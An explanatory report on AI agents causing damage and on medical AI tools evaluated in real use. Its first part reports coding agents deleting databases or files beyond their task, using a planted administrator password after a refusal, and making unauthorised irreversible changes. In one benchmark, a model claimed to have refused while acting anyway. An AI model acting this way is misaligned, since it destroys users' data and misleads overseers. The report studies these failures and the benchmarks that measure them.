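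Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, tested some of these causes separately. They first used a script rather than a model to make 22 typical mistakes on four database systems. The minimum backups that the systems' makers recommend were enough to reverse every loss of protected data. The team then gave six small open models tasks with hidden hazards on nine systems. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from 0% to 15% across database systems and from 3.0% to 16.8% across models. But in more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had deleted only a spare copy of a table.

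Limiting the agents' permissions stopped them from dropping whole tables on most systems, but they could still delete rows, because many real tasks require it. On four of the systems, the loss of original data hardly changed. In 24 of 4,032 trials with limited permissions, an agent read an administrator's password that the team had planted in a table and used it, mostly after the database had refused a command. This resembles what happened at PocketOS, though the models in these trials were far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6.

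### Ordinary failures that agents reach sooner

Amazon's defence applies to the other incidents too. A tired engineer or a faulty script could also have deleted a database through a token with too many permissions, and administrators knew long before coding agents existed that they should limit access and store backups elsewhere. On this view, the companies had poor safeguards and would eventually have lost data anyway. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

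Abdelwahab argues that agents are different because they work faster and take more steps than people do, and their actions are less closely tied to what somebody asked for. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the point is good. Scripts had for years used the same interface that immediately deleted PocketOS's data. But a script carries out the steps its author wrote, and doesn't search unrelated files for another token when one fails.

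He also claims that people stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. The evidence for this is mixed. In two later cases, an agent reported its own mistake to the user without being asked.

Both sides can be right, because a weakness that rarely caused trouble when only people and scripts used a system can cause frequent trouble once agents use it too. This doesn't settle whether agents make more destructive mistakes per task than people, and nobody has published a fair comparison.

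### Why a benchmark score hides the risk

Coding benchmarks like SWE-bench run agents on disposable copies of a codebase and score only the finished patch, so an agent that deletes a database along the way can still get full marks if its patch works.

If an agent makes a destructive error in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, its average score falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 80.00% to 79.99%, even if every such error also makes it fail the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n tasks is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

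| Tasks | Expected destructive errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (one run of SWE-bench Verified) | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 500,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

If 200 developers each give an agent ten tasks a day for 250 working days, their company will run 500,000 tasks a year and should expect about one destructive error a week. If narrow permissions block 90% of these errors and separate backups undo 90% of the rest, the company will permanently lose data about once every two years.

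A benchmark must be very large to show that an agent almost never makes a destructive error. If an agent completes 500 tasks without one, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 170. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 tasks without a destructive error.

### Benchmarks that measure damage

Some researchers instead use tasks in which damage is likely and check for it directly. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 office tasks and compared the whole database before and after each run. In one task, the agent must not make a certain change until a board has approved it. Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs and behaved correctly in the other 27. The change destroyed no data, but Khurdi calls it irreversible because nobody can restore an approval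 that the board never gave. In another task, a smaller model from Mistral deleted records outside its assignment in 9 of 16 runs.

Khurdi took the office environment from an existing benchmark, whose checks missed much of this damage. In the approval task, three of the models caused damage in a total of 20 runs, and the original checks counted 18 of these as successes because they covered only the parts of the database the task was about. Reading the agent's messages would not have been enough either, because Llama 3.3 70B made the unauthorised change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused.

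No model caused damage in every run of any task, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a model is safe. One run would miss the problem with Claude Opus 4.6 about 84% of the time (27/32), and it would take about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. More capable models caused damage in fewer tasks, from 7 of 20 for the smallest model to 1 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage, so these figures do not show how often models cause damage at work.

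*SABER* (2026) tests coding agents in project folders that keep their state and, according to Kaya and colleagues, found harmful-action rates above 54% for every model. The rates differed little between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters, so these results give less reason than Khurdi's to hope that larger models will solve the problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses harmless but vague requests, such as "prepare the directory for a clean run", which an agent might take as permission to delete too much. Such requests are closer to the incidents above, in which nobody asked for a deletion.

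*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, reports three destructive file operations among 515 attempts with logs. One of them deleted a live copy of a database's data. The review of the agents' actions was incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

### Later cases and the missing rate

Similar reports continued through 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The agent was clearing out an old test copy that contained links to the live files, and its clean-up script followed the links and also destroyed the project's stored history. The only source for this account is the developer's post, since deleted,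 in which he admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly to protect his work, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

In October, an agent reportedly deleted a season of a Swedish television show, and the broadcaster postponed the premiere (TechRadar, *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*). In November, a law professor in Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers and returned from lunch to find his syllabus and a year of lecture notes gone. He recovered them from copies on Dropbox (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

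Nobody has published a reliable rate for such incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count has the same weakness as the injury reports about TruDi, because it omits how many tasks agents completed safely. Dramatic cases also spread on social media, while a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Companies that sell coding agents are better placed to estimate a rate, since they can count their agents' tasks and, with customers' permission, search the logs for destructive commands.

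## Medical tools whose test results held up in use

Tools that fail attract more attention than tools that work, so the cases above cannot show how common failure is. Several medical tools have done well in ordinary clinics or in trials with real patients. The strength of the evidence varies, largely because researchers tested the tools in different ways.

### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

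Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. A Google model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

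The model had done extremely well on stored images. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported an AUROC of 0.99 on each of two collections, one from French hospitals that had supplied no training images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) then covered 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme. But these images were all gradable, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis, and a nurse in a clinic cannot leave out patients whose photographs are blurred.

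For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that tried the system. The nurses often took photographs in poor light and saw dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics also had to upload each image, and one nurse said that a slow connection had let hers screen only ten patients in two hours.

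Patients whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. A hypothetical example shows how much this rule could matter. A clinic screens 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have unusable photographs. Of the other 800, 80 have the disease. The model has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%.

| Result | Patients | Sent to a specialist? |
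|---|---|---|
| Unusable photograph | 200 | Yes |
| Disease, correctly flagged | 73 | Yes |
| No disease, false alarm | 36 | Yes |
| Disease, missed | 7 | No |
| No disease, correctly cleared | 684 | No |

The model is right about 757 of the 800 usable photographs, or 95%. The clinic still sends 309 people to a specialist, 200 of them only because their photographs were unusable. If a specialist first reviewed the unusable photographs and cleared 150 of these patients, the clinic would send 159 people, with no change in the model's accuracy.

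Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google made such a change during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and the automatic referrals stopped.

The accuracy results came out two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a precaution. The system missed fewer cases than the specialists and raised about as many false alarms.

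The system seems to have been accurate and awkward to use at the same time. The patients in the 2022 paper attended between December 2018 and March 2020, and Beede writes that her team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy, probably the same one. The good results therefore probably didn't depend on Google first fixing the faults that the fieldwork revealed. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, a figure that includes people with unusable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

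Google has since licensed the model to other companies. In October 2024 it announced that three partners would aim for 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, once they had local regulatory approval. About 1 million of those would be in Thailand, according to *Google ร่วมมือ Perceptra ให้บริการตรวจคัดกรองภาวะเบาหวานขึ้นจอประสาทตาด้วย AI แก่ผู้ด้อยโอกาส 1 ล้านคน* (หวาง, 2025), a post by Google's country director for Thailand. The model had already supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide when Google announced the licences, HIT Consultant reported. Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer also aim to screen 4 million people with AI, according to a 2026 press release on the Thai news site Sanook, though that plan may involve a different product.

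### The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden

The Thai study compared two ways of reading the same images, so it could not show whether patients did better with the system than without it. MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, could address that question because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women joined the trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI product Transpara sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious spots for them.

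The interval cancer figures below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The other figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
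| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings than those in the control group and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so they raised only seven more false alarms.

A higher detection rate may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which means finding breast cancers that grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Overdiagnosis exposes her to treatment she does not need.

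The number of interval cancers is a stricter measure. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening missed some of them, and others grew quickly afterwards. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Finding dangerous cancers earlier should reduce the number of interval cancers, while finding more harmless ones will not. Counting interval cancers also tests the main risk in MASAI's design, that a single radiologist would miss cancers a second would have caught.

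Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

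The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's article states that it does. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the 12% difference as non-significant. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). These counts are encouraging, but the researchers present them only as descriptive.

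Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity in a screening trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so overdiagnosis raises it too. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers.

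The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused trouble. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but such cancers could also be slow-growing. A better argument against overdiagnosis is that about half of the extra non-invasive cancers were high grade, which makes them more likely to become dangerous. Sánchez points out that the trial did not set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The researchers hope to study later screening rounds, when radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women if AI mostly found cancers early.

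The trial used one product and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, lists these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), though he considers the trial much stronger evidence than earlier technical studies. The limit on machines matters in practice because a software upgrade disrupted a different product in Scotland. Less experienced radiologists might also follow the software's mistakes more often, as they did in the experiments on automation bias.

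### Error warnings at clinics in Kenya

The best-known positive study of a language model in routine care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. Penda and OpenAI developed AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician must look at before going on.

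Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, presents the study as an example of AI that supports clinicians instead of replacing them.

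AI Consult avoids two problems that weakened other language models in use. People in the Oxford trial often left out important details, and physicians in the GPT-4 trial had to decide what to ask. AI Consult reads the notes that clinicians already write, and it interrupts only when it finds a possible mistake.

Still, clinicians using the tool made about 84 diagnostic errors for every 100 made without it. The physicians judged the visits from the clinicians' notes. A warning might prompt a clinician to record a symptom she had already asked about, which would make the care look better without changing it. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the study, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

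The study did not establish that fewer errors made patients healthier, though this should eventually follow. Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so only a very large trial could detect an effect on their health.

### The TREWS sepsis alarm

TREWS, a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University, has the evidence on deaths that Epic's alarm lacks. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the alarm sounded before anyone had given antibiotics. Patients whose alarm was confirmed by a doctor or nurse within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, by 3.3 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

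Nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or a slow response, however, so patients whose alarms staff answered quickly may have differed from the rest. Staff may respond faster when the signs of sepsis are clear, and patients with confusing symptoms may be harder to treat. The ward may matter as well. For example, a calm ward might answer alarms faster and also give better care in other ways, so its patients could survive more often even if the quick response made no difference.

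| | Calm ward | Busy ward | Both wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after a quick response | 8 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Deaths after a slow response | 2 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Within each ward, the death rate is the same for quick and slow responses. When the two wards are combined, a quick response seems to prevent a third of the deaths, because patients in the calm ward survive more often and staff there answer more alarms quickly. Researchers can adjust for the ward if they have recorded it, but hospital records rarely show how busy a nurse was at a given moment or how worried a patient looked.

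The comparison also left out patients in hospitals without TREWS. It can suggest that a quick response is better than a slow one, but it doesn't measure the effect of installing the alarm, which could be larger or smaller than 3.3 points. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the system. The study is still better evidence than an AUROC, because it covers real patients and staff who saw the alarms. Showing that the alarm saved lives would require a randomised trial.

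Another sepsis alarm, Duke University's Sepsis Watch, has passed a more common kind of test. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on records of 205,005 emergency department visits at a different health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites, so the model ranked patients well by sepsis risk outside Duke.

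The same study also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity. It was 0.18 to 0.25, so on average at least three of every four alarms would be false.

### How researchers tested these tools

The four main studies all involved new patients rather than stored data, and staff used the tools during real work. The studies differ in what they compared and measured.

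| | Users | Comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai retinal screening | Nurses | Specialists who read the same images | Accuracy |
| MASAI | Radiologists | Women randomly assigned to standard reading | Interval cancers |
| AI Consult | Primary care clinicians | Visits without the tool | Errors in recorded care |
| TREWS | Hospital doctors and nurses | Patients whose alarms staff answered late | Deaths in hospital |

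MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it combines random assignment with an outcome that matters to patients. TREWS measured the most important outcome but had a weaker comparison. The Thai study measured only accuracy, so its results do not include the wasted journeys that Beede's fieldwork found.

A tool can hold up in use even if it scores lower than it did in the laboratory. One early program for detecting diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. In a prospective study of 900 patients in primary care, its sensitivity was 87.2%, a large drop, and its specificity was 90.7%. The program was still accurate enough for its purpose, because Sánchez notes that both figures from the study met the targets the developers had set in advance for the FDA.

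Researchers tested a newer eye tool in several stages. It analyses detailed scans of the retina to decide which patients with suspected swelling need a specialist. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports that the researchers first ran it silently on 603 patients and then conducted a randomised trial with 276. The false-positive referral rate was 69.1% under the usual rule, which referred everybody, and 24.1% with the tool. The tool missed none of the patients in its group who had the condition, but there were only about 42 of them, so the true share of missed cases could still be as high as 7%.

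Some benefits of these tools have little to do with their accuracy. People who received AI-supported screening for diabetic eye disease were almost twice as likely to attend a follow-up appointment with a specialist as those in a comparison group, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). A test on stored images could not have detected this effect, because it does not track whether patients attend appointments.

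Local adjustment mattered in Thailand, where the clinics changed how they handled rejected images. It may matter elsewhere even with the same model, because staff and equipment may differ. A trial result applies most directly to hospitals that use the tool as the trial did, including who reads the output and what they do next.

Tools also need monitoring after launch. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) describes one way to monitor Google's retinal model. American ophthalmologists regraded about 1% of the photographs from 45 sites in southern India, and the researchers compared those grades with the model's. This takes expert time, but it can reveal errors that nobody at the clinic noticed.

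Relying on users to report problems is cheaper but much less informative. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examined a language model that staff at an American medical centre could consult from within patients' records. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer, but did so in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Junior doctors used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it more. A hospital that looked only at the ratings would know little about the answers its junior doctors received. The ratings also measure whether users liked an answer, which may not match whether it was correct.

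### How common such testing is

Studies like MASAI are rare. Kim and colleagues (2019) examined 516 studies of AI for diagnosis from medical images and found that only 31 (6%) included external validation. The share may have risen since. The review of 519 language model studies, only 5% of which used real patient data, also found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions, according to Handler. Real patient data can come from old records, so the share of studies that followed new patients was probably even lower.

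Readers can judge a study's tests only if the researchers describe them. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline that Collins and colleagues published in 2024, lists 27 items that a paper on a medical prediction model should report. Researchers should state where and when they collected their data, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values and how the test data differed from the training data. They should also say how they checked whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

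If a report on the first version of Epic's sepsis model had followed TRIPOD+AI, hospitals would have known that billing codes defined sepsis in the training data. But TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting only. A paper can follow every item and describe a model that nobody has tested outside one hospital, so buyers still have to read how the study was done.

Reporting standards also cannot make a small benefit larger. In his blog post *AI for Healthcare*, the computer scientist Reiter gives the example of programs that draft doctors' reports. In 2022 his student Francesco Moramarco found that one such program cut report-writing time by 9% in real use. Language models have improved greatly since, but in 2025 Lukac and colleagues found a reduction of only 9.5% for the best program they tested. Doctors still have to check the drafts, which may be why better models have saved them so little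 extra time. A 9% reduction would save about five minutes a day for a doctor who spends a tenth of a nine-hour day on reports.
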